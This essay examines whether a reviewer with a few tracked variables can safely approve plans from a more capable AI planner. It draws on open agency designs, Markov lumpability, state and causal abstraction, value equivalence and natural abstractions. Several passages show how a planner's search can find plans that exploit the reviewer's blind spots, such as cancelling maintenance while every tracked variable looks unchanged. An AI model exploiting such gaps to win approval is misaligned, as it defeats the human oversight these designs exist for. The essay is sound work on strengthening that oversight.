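# Whether a few tracked variables are enough to judge an AI system's plan

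## What does it mean for a few variables to be enough?

In several proposals for safe artificial intelligence (AI), a planner searches for a plan and proposes it, a separate reviewer approves or rejects it, and other people or machines then carry it out. The reviewer may be a person, an institution or another machine. Separating these roles matters most when the planner knows more than the reviewer. For example, a planning system may have worked through millions of details of a power grid or a drug supply chain, while the people who must approve its plan have only a summary and a few days to review it.

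If the reviewer had to reproduce everything the planner modelled, reviewing a plan would require a trusted system as powerful as the untrusted one. The hope is that a much simpler model will do, because a few quantities, such as deaths, money moved and accounts accessed, may predict the consequences people care about well enough to support a decision. Whether this hope is reasonable depends a good deal on what "enough" means.

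### Two published designs

Eric Drexler, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, calls his version the open agency model. He contrasts it with the older picture of a single agent that makes its plans internally, possibly in a form nobody can interpret, and then acts on them. In an open agency, generative models produce many different proposals, most of which are never used. Independent critics help people choose among the proposals, task-oriented agents carry out the chosen proposal in increments, under budgets and schedules, and separate monitors guide revisions. Drexler has in mind large projects such as building a factory or developing a drug. He stresses that the model describes roles and doesn't limit the ability of whatever fills them, so the planner could be arbitrarily capable. The model protects the reviewer partly by requiring plans to exist outside the planner,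 in a form that other components can act on, and Drexler considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection. This helps, but a reviewer can read every step of a plan and still not know what the steps will cause.

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, proposed a more formal design in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. Kolly and Segerie, whose plain account of the design davidad proofread, say it took its name and many of its high-level ideas from Drexler. The design separates three activities: modeling the world and finding out what people want, planning against that model, and acting in real time. AI services draft the world model and humans check it. A planning system then looks for policies that do well in the model, and an automated checker tries to prove limits on how badly each policy could turn out. Before deployment, a review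 process gives the affected parties reports on the proposed policy and on what would happen without it. The central planner gets all its information from the reviewed world model. This narrows the gap in knowledge between planner and reviewer but does not remove errors that both inherit from the model.

The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis is the part of davidad's design that bears most directly on tracked variables. According to the hypothesis, there is a set of features of the world's future course, understandable to humans, such that keeping them all near zero is feasible and would make existential safety very likely. Each feature measures violation, with zero meaning none. The hypothesis is about avoiding disaster, so a set of features could satisfy it while leaving out most of what people value.

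The design has since changed. In March 2024 davidad added a note that his programme thesis for ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had largely superseded the draft. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) records his decision to drop the programme's machine-learning strand because he expected frontier models to acquire the needed abilities anyway. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 restatement of the thesis, judges timely international agreement on a "gatekeeper" workflow less likely than before and concentrates on tools for mathematical modelling and verification. As machines take over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still audit. Turan, Collins and colleagues, including davidad, also describe a much simpler version, a minimal prototype whose "world model"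 is a council of experts writing down what they think a policy would lead to.

### What a simple model leaves out

Tracked variables are the quantities that a reviewer's model represents. A coarse model predicts these variables from one another and leaves out the rest of the world, so two situations that match on every tracked variable are the same in the model, however much they differ otherwise. Those other differences are the fine detail.

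Sometimes a reviewer needs only one variable. Kolly and Segerie report davidad's example that if the sound pressure level stays below 80 decibels, a listener can be confident that their hearing is safe without understanding anything about music. The reviewer can ignore melody and harmony because sound harms the ear through its pressure. But a decibel reading cannot show whether a song's lyrics will incite a riot. That harm would occur through an omitted pathway, a causal route from the plan to the consequence that passes through no tracked variable.

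A small numerical example shows how much damage an omitted pathway can do. Suppose a plan affects a large fleet of industrial plants, and each plant is stable, fragile or failed. The reviewer sees only whether a plant is running or failed. Stable plants fail with probability 0.001 a year and fragile ones with probability 0.2. If 95% of the running plants are stable, the yearly failure rate across the fleet is

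0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01095,

or about 0.011. A reviewer could estimate this figure by counting failures in fleets with the same mix, without ever learning that there are two kinds of running plant, and the forecast would be correct.

Now the planner proposes to save money by cancelling maintenance, which makes every plant fragile. On the day the plan takes effect, all the plants are still running, so the tracked variable has not changed. The coarse model still forecasts a failure rate of 0.011, but the true rate has risen to 0.2, about eighteen times higher. The model omits the path from cancelled maintenance through fragility to failure. If stable and fragile plants failed at the same rate, the coarse model would be exact however the plan changed the mix of the two. That is the simplest case in which the formal conditions for dropping detail hold.

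This example raises three questions, and evidence on one is often weak evidence on the others. The first is how to predict ordinary cases, meaning failures in a fleet that nobody has interfered with, and the count of past failures does this well. Predicting the effect of an intervention, a deliberate change to part of the system, is harder because the change may disturb the mix that the count depended on. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on AI systems that carry quantitative safety guarantees, gives an example from driving. A million safe miles suggest a failure rate below one in a million miles, but the estimate might stop holding if human drivers get used to autonomous cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. Judging a plan that a planner has selected from very many is harder still, because a search for cheap plans that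 keep every plant running is likely to find ones that cancel maintenance, whether or not anyone intended harm.

### Enough for which consequence, which plans and how much error

Whether "running or failed" is enough information about a plant depends on what the information is for. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) make the same point about scientific models in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper on estimating the risk of rare catastrophes. They prefer to ask whether a model is adequate, meaning that it can predict the relevant features of a system at the required precision, rather than whether it is correct. Newtonian mechanics is incorrect but adequate for many purposes, though not for calculating the orbitals of electrons. A climate model that predicts only global temperature and rainfall may be adequate for some questions, but working out how emissions will affect the well-being of future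 generations requires knowing the local changes.

For a reviewer, three things have to be fixed: the consequence, the set of plans and the tolerable error. Write c(p) for the true size or probability of the consequence under plan p, and ĉ(p) for the coarse model's prediction. The model is sufficient for that consequence, over a set of plans S and within an error ε, if

|c(p) − ĉ(p)| ≤ ε for every plan p in S.

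In the plant example, let f be the share of running plants that are fragile. The true failure rate is then 0.001 + 0.199f, while the coarse model always predicts 0.01095. If the reviewer can rule out any plan that takes the fragile share above 10%, the true rate lies between 0.001 and 0.0209, so the coarse model is sufficient for the remaining plans at a tolerance of 0.01. If the reviewer admits all plans, the error can reach 0.189, and the model is insufficient for almost any purpose. Sufficiency also depends on which consequence the reviewer wants to predict. The same model gives the exact number of plants running today under every plan.

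The set of plans is the easiest of the three to forget, because a forecaster working on ordinary cases never has to specify it. A reviewer does, because even if five variables predicted past outcomes well, the planner's proposal may not resemble past cases. Whether the variables are enough also depends on who uses the model. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) draws on the philosopher Wendy Parker, whom it quotes as saying that a model has to suit its target, user, methodology and background circumstances jointly. A model that serves an experienced plant engineer, who would ask about maintenance unprompted, may not serve a reviewer who looks only at the tracked variable.

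Since the reviewer's task is to decide, one could also define sufficiency by the quality of the decision. *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation* (2026) does this for statistical beliefs. Let P be the full set of beliefs about the world and Q a simplified substitute. Q is ε-adequate if at least one of the best actions under Q is, when judged under P, no more than ε worse than the best available action. Adequacy in this sense is "deliberately indexed by the downstream task", and Q may be wrong about many things as long as the resulting choice is nearly as good as the best one.

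The "at least one" condition is too weak when somebody else picks the plan. Judged by failures alone, keeping maintenance and cancelling it are tied in the coarse model. The definition counts the model as adequate because one of the tied plans is good, but the planner decides which one to submit for approval. A reviewer therefore needs the same paper's stricter version, which requires every action that is best under Q to be acceptable under P.

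### Forecasting, ranking and bounding

A reviewer can use a coarse model to forecast the likely outcome, rank several plans, or bound how bad things could get. A model may be good for one of these uses and useless for another.

Forecasting requires the most accuracy from a model, because the number itself has to be about right. Ranking plans can require less. *Accuracy in Spreadsheet Modelling Systems* (2008) holds that business models used for broad insight into alternative courses of action can tolerate large inaccuracies, though it accepts that perfection may be appropriate for computing a tax payment. If the fragile share in the plant example had been 20% all along, the true failure rate would be about 0.041, nearly four times the forecast. The model would still correctly rank two plans that differ only in how many plants they keep running, because the error affects both plans alike.

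That tolerance disappears when the plans differ in fine detail. Suppose one plan for a fleet of one hundred plants closes two and makes the other ninety-eight stable, while a rival plan closes none and makes all of them fragile. The coarse model predicts that about 97 plants will be running after a year under the first plan and about 99 under the second, so it ranks the second higher. The true figures are about 98 under the first plan and 80 under the second.

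Bounding means finding a limit that holds whatever the fine details are, rather than predicting the outcome. If the reviewer knows that no running plant fails with probability above 0.2, then 0.2 bounds the fleet's failure rate for any mix of stable and fragile plants, even if maintenance is cancelled. Dalrymple and colleagues lean towards bounding. They want the world model to cover all effects relevant to the safety specification and, where feasible, to overestimate them conservatively. They doubt anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and interpretably, so they suggest listing a set of things each person might do and checking that the plan is safe under every one of them. Ammann's programme includes a similar example of a specification, which sets an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

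A bound may be too loose to use. A reviewer who accepts failure rates up to 0.05 and knows only that the rate is at most 0.2 would have to reject every plan for the fleet, including leaving it alone. A bound also depends on its assumptions. If some plan could push plants into a worse condition, with a failure rate of 0.6, the 0.2 limit was never valid for that plan.

Ord and colleagues work out what this dependence means for very small risks. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument for its improbability is sound. Then

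P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the argument is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. So when a coarse model gives a very low risk, a reviewer should spend most of the remaining effort checking the model's assumptions.

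### The case for simple models and the case against

People already manage complicated things with simple models. Bank supervisors track capital and liquidity, hospital managers track deaths and infections, and an engineer approves a bridge from its loads and the strength of its materials without knowing who will cross it. Dalrymple and colleagues cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theoretical understanding later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. They add that a world model need not be complete, since the right amount of detail depends on the safety specification and the context of use. The bridge record is an encouraging example of what well-chosen variables can achieve, but it is weaker evidence about AI planners, which, unlike traffic and weather, can search for cases that the engineer forgot.

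A planner that searches widely may find exactly the cases a simple model gets wrong. This can happen without any ill will if the planner has many plans to choose from and the model's errors can inflate a plan's score. One reader of davidad's proposal warned that whatever is able to find the required policy also puts "adversarial pressure" on the theorem meant to certify it. Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the related worry that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This seems right, but it shows only that the planner could have such a model, and the reviewer still has a simpler one.

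The design that davidad proposed checks each plan against a range of world models and judges it by the model that predicts the worst outcome. The hope is that for any dangerous plan, at least one model will predict harm that shows up in the variables the reviewer tracks, so the plan will fail. The reader who raised the objection thought that much of the work lay in choosing the range, which must be wide enough to catch the dangerous plans and narrow enough that some useful plan still passes. The reader also argued that if the idea works, a much smaller example of it should work too, and reported that davidad agreed and had it on his list of things to demonstrate.

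## When can detail be dropped without error?

The fleet model that records each plant only as running or failed would be exact if stable and fragile plants failed at the same rate. Several bodies of theory give more general conditions for dropping detail without error. The oldest covers systems that nobody controls, and later work covers systems in which somebody chooses actions or deliberately changes a variable. The conditions are harder to meet when the planner has more freedom.

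### Merging states that behave alike

A Markov chain is a system that moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on where it is now and not on how it got there. Merging several states into one usually destroys this property, as *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes, because the history of the merged system then contains clues about the hidden detail. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell, in their textbook on Markov chains, gave the condition under which merging does no harm. Any two states in the same group must have equal probabilities of moving to each group. Write P(x, y) for the probability of moving from state x to state y. The chain is lumpable if, for every pair of groups G and H,

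the sum of P(x, y) over all y in H is the same for every x in G.

These common sums are the transition probabilities of the coarse model. Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016) point out in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, and illustrate it with Kemeny and Snell's weather in the Land of Oz. After a sunny day, rain and snow each have probability 1/2. After a rainy day the probabilities are 1/4 for sun, 1/2 for rain and 1/4 for snow, and after a snowy day they are 1/4 for sun, 1/4 for rain and 1/2 for snow. Rain and snow differ, since each tends to persist, but both are followed by sun with probability 1/4. A forecaster can therefore merge them into "bad weather" and still give the exact probability of sun. In the same system, merging sun with rain into "no snow" fails, because snow follows sun with probability 1/2 and rain with probability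 1/4.

The plants fail Kemeny and Snell's test because stable and fragile plants both belong to the group "running" but move to "failed" with different probabilities, 0.001 and 0.2. Atay and colleagues suggest measuring such a violation by the largest gap between how the summary actually changes next and what the coarse model predicts. By this measure, the best single failure rate is 0.1005, halfway between the two, and it is wrong by 0.0995 for every plant. Merging the two kinds also makes a plant's history useful for predicting failure. If nobody repairs or replaces anything, the fragile plants tend to fail early, so the failure rate among running plants falls from 0.011 in the first year to about 0.002 in the eleventh, and a plant's age becomes evidence of which kind it is.

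Sometimes one extra variable fixes a bad merger. Atay and colleagues describe a model of opinion in which people belong to two communities. At each step one person copies the opinion of another, who is more likely to come from the same community. Suppose each community has fifty people, contact between two people from different communities is a tenth as likely as contact between two from the same community, and fifty people in total hold opinion A. If those fifty make up one whole community, opinions can change only through contact between the communities. If each community is evenly split, a change at the next step is 5.5 times as likely. A reviewer who tracks only the total therefore cannot predict how likely a change is. Tracking the number of people who hold A in each community is enough to predict this exactly, and it reduces about 10³⁰ detailed situations to 51 × 51 = 2,601.

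The subtotals work because the members of a community are interchangeable in this model. Atay and colleagues conclude that the more varied a system's parts and their interactions are, the less likely a useful exact reduction is. Such a reduction is therefore unlikely for a hospital or a power grid, where no two parts are quite alike.

### When somebody chooses the actions

A plan changes the probabilities, so the reviewer needs a condition that holds for everything the planner might do. The usual framework is the Markov decision process, a Markov chain with a choice of actions in each state. The action affects which state comes next, and each step earns a reward, a number measuring how good the step was. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state.

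In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman brought the many existing ways of merging states in such problems into one scheme with five types. The strictest type carries Kemeny and Snell's condition over directly. In the notation of *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), slightly simplified, states s₁ and s₂ may share a group only if, for every action a and every group H,

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a), and

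the sum of P(s′ | s₁, a) over all s′ in H equals the sum of P(s′ | s₂, a) over all s′ in H,

where R is the reward. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has a simple example, in which somebody walks down an empty hallway towards an exit at the far end. Position across the hallway makes no difference to progress, so a hallway ten squares wide and a hundred long needs only 100 states instead of 1,000. If somebody puts a pillar in the way, the squares just in front of it stop being equivalent, because a step forward from one of them now gets the walker nowhere.

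The condition must hold for every available action, including those not yet taken. Two plants, one with a backup generator and one without, may fail equally often for decades while the grid supplies both. They stop being interchangeable once the available actions include cutting that supply. Records from the years of steady supply cannot show this difference, however many plants they cover.

Even when the condition holds, it covers only plans that the coarse model can represent. A planner with access to the fine detail can propose one action for rainy days and another for snowy days, but a model with only a "bad weather" state cannot represent that plan. A summary that is exact for the system alone may then not be exact for the system under the plan. To avoid this, the reviewer can require plans to treat merged states alike or add the distinction to the model.

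The other four types in the scheme preserve less, so they permit more merging. In the table below, the value of an action is the total reward expected after taking it. The middle column gives results from the 2006 work, as reported by Walsh, Li and Littman in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The last column follows from the definitions.

| What merged states must share | Is the best plan in the merged problem really the best? | Can a reviewer value any plan that treats merged states alike? |
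|---|---|---|
| Rewards and probabilities of reaching each group, for every action | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action, assuming the best choices afterwards | Yes | No |
| The best action and its value | Yes | No |
| The best action only | Not always | No |

A small grid world in the paper by Walsh and colleagues shows how much more detail a model can drop under the looser rules. A walker has a position, a colour and a counter, and incurs a penalty for changing the colour or the counter. The penalty for changing the colour depends on the current colour, so a model that preserves the value of every action has to track it. Changing the colour is never the best action, so a model that preserves only the best action and its value can leave the colour out. Both models can leave out the counter.

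The loosest rule, which preserves only the best action, drops too much detail. Suppose a visitor can enter room A or room B, and the best action in either room is to press a button, which gives a reward of 10 in A and nothing in B. Because the best action is the same, the rule allows merging the rooms. But if entering B also gives a reward of 1, the merged problem makes B look better, since both doors appear to lead to the same place. The visitor then chooses B and ends up with 1 instead of 10. The merged description is enough for someone already inside a room to choose an action, but not for someone who has to approve the choice of door.

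The kinds of summary in the third and fourth rows of the table have a further problem when the reviewer doesn't trust the planner. They preserve an action's value assuming that good choices follow it, and the planner's proposal may not contain good choices. To evaluate any plan that arrives, the reviewer needs one of the two strictest kinds of summary. The looser kinds suit someone who will also do the planning.

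### Intervening and summarising in either order

So far the planner has chosen from a fixed list of actions. Reviewers often ask instead what would happen if a tracked variable itself changed, for example if spending rose by a tenth. They can answer such questions with a causal model, which records which variables directly influence which others. An intervention, written do(A = a), sets the variable A to the value a and leaves the mechanisms that determine the other variables unchanged.

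In 2017 Paul Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a test of whether a coarse causal model agrees with a detailed one. Intervening on the detailed system and then summarising the result must give the same answer as summarising the intervention and then applying it in the coarse model. Write τ for the map that turns detailed values into tracked ones. In a version close to that of Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, the requirement is

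P_detailed(τ(B) = b | do(A = a)) = P_coarse(b | do(τ(a))), for every a and b.

It follows that any two detailed interventions with the same summary must have the same effect on the tracked outcome.

Total cholesterol is the standard example of a variable that fails this test. The philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines used it in 2004. Total cholesterol is, roughly, the sum of low-density cholesterol (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density cholesterol (HDL), which in the example protects against it. Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Take a patient with an LDL of 130, an HDL of 50 and a 10% risk of heart disease. Let each extra unit of LDL add 0.1 percentage points to the risk, and let each extra unit of HDL remove 0.2. Raising the total from 180 to 200 through LDL brings the risk to 12%. Raising it by the same amount through HDL brings the risk down to 6%. "Set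 total cholesterol to 200" therefore has no definite effect, because it doesn't specify which component to change. (Whether raising HDL really protects the heart is disputed, but the argument needs only that the two effects differ.)

Total cholesterol might still predict heart disease well in a survey if people with high totals mostly have high LDL, because the total then carries most of the relevant information. But a treatment can produce the same total with an unusual amount of LDL, in which case the prediction may be wrong.

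A reviewer can restore the agreement by tracking LDL and HDL separately, or by considering only treatments that act on LDL alone, since a given change in the total then has a single effect on risk. With the invented numbers, even one variable would be enough if it were LDL minus twice HDL, because the risk depends only on that quantity. The error came from the choice of summary, not from using only one variable. But that index would work only for heart disease, and a disease that depended on LDL and HDL in a different proportion would need its own.

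In 2019, Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern tightened Rubenstein and colleagues' definition, which compares probabilities. That comparison can miss a real disagreement between two models if the background conditions happen to have the right distribution. In a fleet where 95% of the running plants are stable, for example, the average failure rate hides such a disagreement. Beckers and Halpern therefore require the models to agree under all background conditions, and their strongest definition covers every possible intervention on the coarse variables instead of a chosen list. The looser definition may be enough for forecasting, but the stricter ones suit a reviewer better, because the planner can change the background conditions and may think of interventions that were not on the list.

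Englberger and Dhami restate this family of definitions in category theory, the mathematics of structure-preserving maps. Under their rule, a modeller can safely delete a variable from a causal diagram and join its causes directly to its effect, as long as the variable influences no more than one other variable. Suppose a budget cut reduces maintenance, which leads to breakdowns. A modeller can leave maintenance out and draw an arrow from the budget to the breakdowns. This no longer works if the maintenance crew also files the breakdown reports, because fewer crew hours then mean more breakdowns and fewer reports of them. Someone using a coarse diagram without the crew would take the reports as a fair guide to the breakdowns. Englberger and Dhami show that causal calculations on the coarse diagram remain valid for the detailed one if the modeller instead merges variables or marks the crew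 as a hidden common cause.

They also separate two reasons for treating detailed values as the same: the values may have the same effects, or the same causes may bring them about in the same way. Their example of the latter adapts one from Beckers and Halpern, in which a campaign can show either or both of two advertisements to 100 voters. For a suitable group of voters, the number of yes votes screens off the individual votes from the advertisements. In other words, once the number is known, the advertisements carry no further information about who voted which way. In symbols,

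P(votes | advertisements) = P(votes | number of yes votes) × P(number of yes votes | advertisements).

This makes the count a complete record of what the campaign did to the group, but the count may not determine what happens next. If the outcome depends on whether one particular voter, such as a committee chair, voted yes, the count leaves out what matters. A reviewer mostly cares about consequences, so the useful way to merge values is to group those with the same effects.

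Exact agreement is rare outside examples, so Beckers and Halpern, with Frederick Eberhardt, later defined approximate causal abstraction, which allows the two models to disagree somewhat. Using it requires choosing how to combine the disagreement across interventions. Suppose that 99% of treatments in use act through LDL, so the coarse model predicts a 12% risk at a total cholesterol of 200. That prediction is right for those treatments and wrong by six percentage points for the remaining 1%. The average error is only 0.06 points, but a planner could propose one of the remaining treatments, so the reviewer should use the largest error over the interventions the planner could propose.

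### How much a model must get right

A reviewer who wants only a few numbers from a model can tolerate a good deal of error elsewhere in it. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise. They start from a set of policies and a set of functions, each of which assigns a number to every state. For a reviewer, the functions can stand for concerns, such as the deaths or financial losses that go with each state. Under a policy π, the updated score of a state s is

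T_π v(s) = expected value of [r + γ v(s′)],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, v is the function and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. Two models are value equivalent if they produce the same updated scores for every policy in the first set and every function in the second. They may disagree about everything else.

Suppose an action leaves a plant intact, damaged or destroyed with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the losses are 0, 1 and 2 million. The expected loss is 0.8 million. A model with probabilities 0.2, 0.8 and 0 gives the same expected loss, so it is equivalent for a reviewer who wants only that figure, even though it wrongly rules out destruction. If the reviewer also wants the probability of destruction, only the true probabilities give both figures correctly. The probability of destruction must be 0.3, the expected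 loss then fixes the probability of damage at 0.2, and the probability that the plant stays intact must be the remaining 0.5.

Proposition 2 of the paper generalises this for the case where the reward is already known. Let |S| be the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Let m be the number of independent policies, meaning that no policy in the set is a state-by-state mixture of the others, and let k be the number of independent functions. The space of adequate models then has dimension at most

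|S| (|S||A| − mk),

where the dimension is the number of quantities one can still vary freely without making the model inadequate. To see where the formula comes from, note that a full model lists a probability for every combination of state, action and next state, which makes |S| × |S| × |A| entries. Each pairing of a policy with a function imposes one equation per starting state, so there are |S| × mk equations, and each one removes a degree of freedom.

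With 10 states and 3 actions, an unrestricted model has 9 × 10 × 3 = 270 free quantities, since the last probability in each set of ten follows from the other nine. Three independent policies are the most there can be with three actions, and they are enough to represent every policy. For m = 3 the bound gives:

| Independent functions (k) | Greatest possible dimension |
|---|---|
| 2 | 240 |
| 5 | 150 |
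| 10 | 0 |

When the bound is zero, only the true model is left. The bound is somewhat loose because it ignores that probabilities add up to one. With a single function it is still 270, which is no restriction, and the actual degrees of freedom can reach zero before k reaches 10. The number of policies matters as much as the number of functions. With ten functions, the bound is 200 under one policy and zero under all three.

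The more plans and concerns a reviewer must cover, the fewer simplifications are adequate. If only the true model is adequate, no simpler one will do, though having many adequate models doesn't guarantee that one of them is simple. In *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, Millidge (2021) reaches a similar view from statistics. He judges a summary by the questions people ask of it, and finds that it can answer every possible question perfectly only if it contains enough information to reconstruct the system's whole probability distribution.

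A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), requires a model to be right only about each policy's long-run value under a single fixed reward. Many simplified models can meet this requirement even when it covers every policy. For instance, a model may give completely wrong predictions about the background of an image if the background never affects the reward. Any policy that is best under such a model is also best in reality. A reviewer who could express everything that matters as one number would therefore be in a much better position than one with ten separate concerns.

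The guarantee holds only if the model is right about every policy that always takes the same action in the same state. If the model is wrong only about the single best policy, planning with it can miss that policy. The guarantee also assumes a fixed reward, which is an even stronger assumption. If the affected people later add a concern, or disagree about how to weigh deaths against money, a model that was adequate for the old reward may be useless for the new one.

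The case for tailoring a model to its use is still strong when the model has to be small. In a four-room maze, a ball-catching game and a pole-balancing task, Grimm and colleagues compared models trained to be value equivalent with models trained in the ordinary way to predict the next state. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, most clearly when model capacity was low. In these tests, the experimenters knew in advance which reward the model would be used for.

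### What small violations cost

In practice merged states are at best nearly alike, and the cost of the difference depends on how far ahead the plan runs. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, allow two states to share a group if the value of every action, assuming the best choices afterwards, differs between them by at most ε. They then solve the merged problem and apply its best policy to the real one. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the loss compared with the truly best policy is at most

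2ε / (1 − γ)².

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter, and also the maximum total reward possible. For ε = 0.001, the bound is as follows.

| Discount factor γ | Steps that count | Greatest possible reward | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Making the horizon ten times longer makes the bound a hundred times larger. In the last row, the bound exceeds the greatest possible reward, so it guarantees nothing. To get a useful guarantee over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be below 0.0005.

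Merging states because their rewards and transition probabilities are similar gives a worse bound. Abel and colleagues replace 1/(1 − γ)² with

(1 + γ(|S| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³,

which grows with the cube of the horizon and also with the number of detailed states. With ten states, ten steps that count and ε = 0.001, the bound on the loss is 18.2 out of a possible 10. The guarantee is already empty in a toy problem. These are worst-case figures, and Abel and colleagues found in simulations that they could merge many states at a modest cost. But the worst case is relevant when a planner is looking for unusual plans. The bounds also apply only to the policy that is best in the merged problem, so they don't cover a plan that somebody else worked out with access to the fine detail.

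Long-range prediction can deteriorate faster still. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* notes that a model that is nearly right about one step can have an error that grows exponentially with the number of steps, though some smoothness assumptions reduce the growth. Errors build up because each prediction becomes the input for the next. Suppose the model adds an error of 0.001 at every step. In a system that halves existing differences at each step, the total error never reaches 0.002. After ten steps, it reaches 0.01 in a system that leaves differences unchanged and passes 1 in a system that doubles them. Before trusting a long forecast, a reviewer should find out whether the system tends to damp or amplify small differences.

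Discounting keeps the bounds finite by giving later consequences less weight, which is easier to justify for money than for deaths. A reviewer who counts a death in twenty years almost as heavily as one tomorrow is using a γ close to 1, where the guarantees are weakest. Approving a plan in short stages helps, because measuring the tracked variables again after each stage stops errors in them from building up. But it doesn't help with detail that the measurements miss, such as plants that have become fragile.

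## Does the physical world come with good summaries?

The exact conditions for dropping detail rarely hold outside simple examples, yet people predict a good deal about hospitals and power grids from a few numbers. This may be because physical processes destroy most detail before it can affect anything far away, leaving a few quantities that anyone predicting the system would end up using. If so, a reviewer could hope to find those quantities inside the planner's model, however large it is.

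### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. In a 2022 interview on episode 15 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he divided it into three claims. The first is that a system's effects on things far away depend on only a small part of the information about it. The second is that people's everyday concepts mostly correspond to that information. The third is that many other kinds of mind that have to do well in the same world will arrive at roughly the same concepts.

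Wentworth's example is a water bottle. It contains an astronomical number of particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation, and a lid that opens adds at most six more. Someone across the room who wants to know whether the bottle will fall off the table needs those numbers and can ignore the vibrations of the plastic. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, a set of his slides from the Topos Institute, lists singular values, which measure how strongly each pattern of joint variation shows up in a system. They fall from about 598,000 to 121 and then to 0.19, so a single pattern accounts for nearly all the joint variation. A reviewer should be careful with this kind of evidence, because even if a pattern hardly varies in ordinary data, changing it can still cause damage.

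Some of the three claims could be true and others false. A good summary might exist that no human has thought of, or people might share a concept that a machine never forms. A small adequate model exists only if the first claim is true, and the reviewer can ask the planner about the model's variables only if the third is true. If the second is true, the reviewer is more likely to be tracking the right sort of thing already. Wentworth said on AXRP that people care about trousers, windows and trees and hardly at all about fluctuations in quantum fields, so a measure of a plan's impact should use large-scale quantities too. That supports tracking things like deaths and money, but the reviewer still has to decide which large-scale quantities to track.

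### Why detail gets lost on the way

The mathematical work began with a result about information at a distance. *The Telephone Theorem* takes its name from the children's game in which a whispered message passes down a line and comes out garbled. To apply the idea to a toaster, imagine the toaster inside a series of nested shells of air. Any influence on the outside world has to pass through every shell in turn. Let M₀ be the state of the toaster and M₁, M₂ and so on the states of the shells. Each shell depends on the toaster only through the shell before it, so information about the toaster can be lost on the way out but never regained:

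I(M₀; M₁) ≥ I(M₀; M₂) ≥ I(M₀; M₃) ≥ … ≥ 0.

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits you learn about one thing by observing another. It never rises from one shell to the next and cannot fall below zero, so it must eventually level off. The losses between successive shells therefore shrink towards zero, and any information that gets very far must by then be passing from shell to shell almost perfectly.

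Suppose a message consists of two bits, and each step copies the first perfectly but flips the second with probability 0.1. After n steps the first bit is still certain to be correct, while the second is correct with probability (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2, which is 90% after one step and 55% after ten. After twenty steps it is 50.6%, and the second bit is practically worthless.

A reviewer needs the surviving information to be small, but the theorem doesn't show that it is. The theorem would also hold in a world where every shell copied everything perfectly. Wentworth once made a stronger claim on this point and later conceded that he had overstated it. The theorem also describes a limit at great distance, while most decisions concern intermediate distances. A gear's speed matters to a person standing next to the machine and makes no difference to anything in another galaxy, but the theorem doesn't identify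 the distance at which it stops mattering.

Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, described a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth replied that different information survives in different directions. So the right summary of a plan may depend on where the affected people are. A television episode arrives with all its detail intact because engineers built the equipment to preserve it. Computers, bank ledgers and contracts also preserve arbitrary detail. When a plan works through such systems, a reviewer has little reason to ignore the details on the grounds that noise will erase them.

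### Fast parts and slow parts

An older result explains why summaries can also work over moderate stretches of time. In 1961 the economists Herbert Simon and Albert Ando studied what they called nearly decomposable systems, whose variables fall into groups with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. At first each group settles into its own internal balance, almost independently of the others. Over a longer period the groups affect one another, but each roughly keeps its internal proportions. One aggregate variable per group can then approximate the system's long-run behavior, and the approximation improves as the links between groups get weaker.

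The fleet of plants illustrates this if maintenance crews are at work. Suppose that each week a stable plant becomes fragile with probability 0.02 and the crews restore a fragile one with probability 0.38. The fragile share then settles at 0.02/(0.02 + 0.38), or 5%, and any departure from that share shrinks by 40% a week. Even a fleet that starts entirely fragile is only about 5.6% fragile after ten weeks. Only roughly one plant in ninety fails each year, so the mix recovers long before many plants fail. A reviewer who knows only how many plants are running can therefore forecast failures well, even though the two kinds of plant do not pass the exact test for merging.

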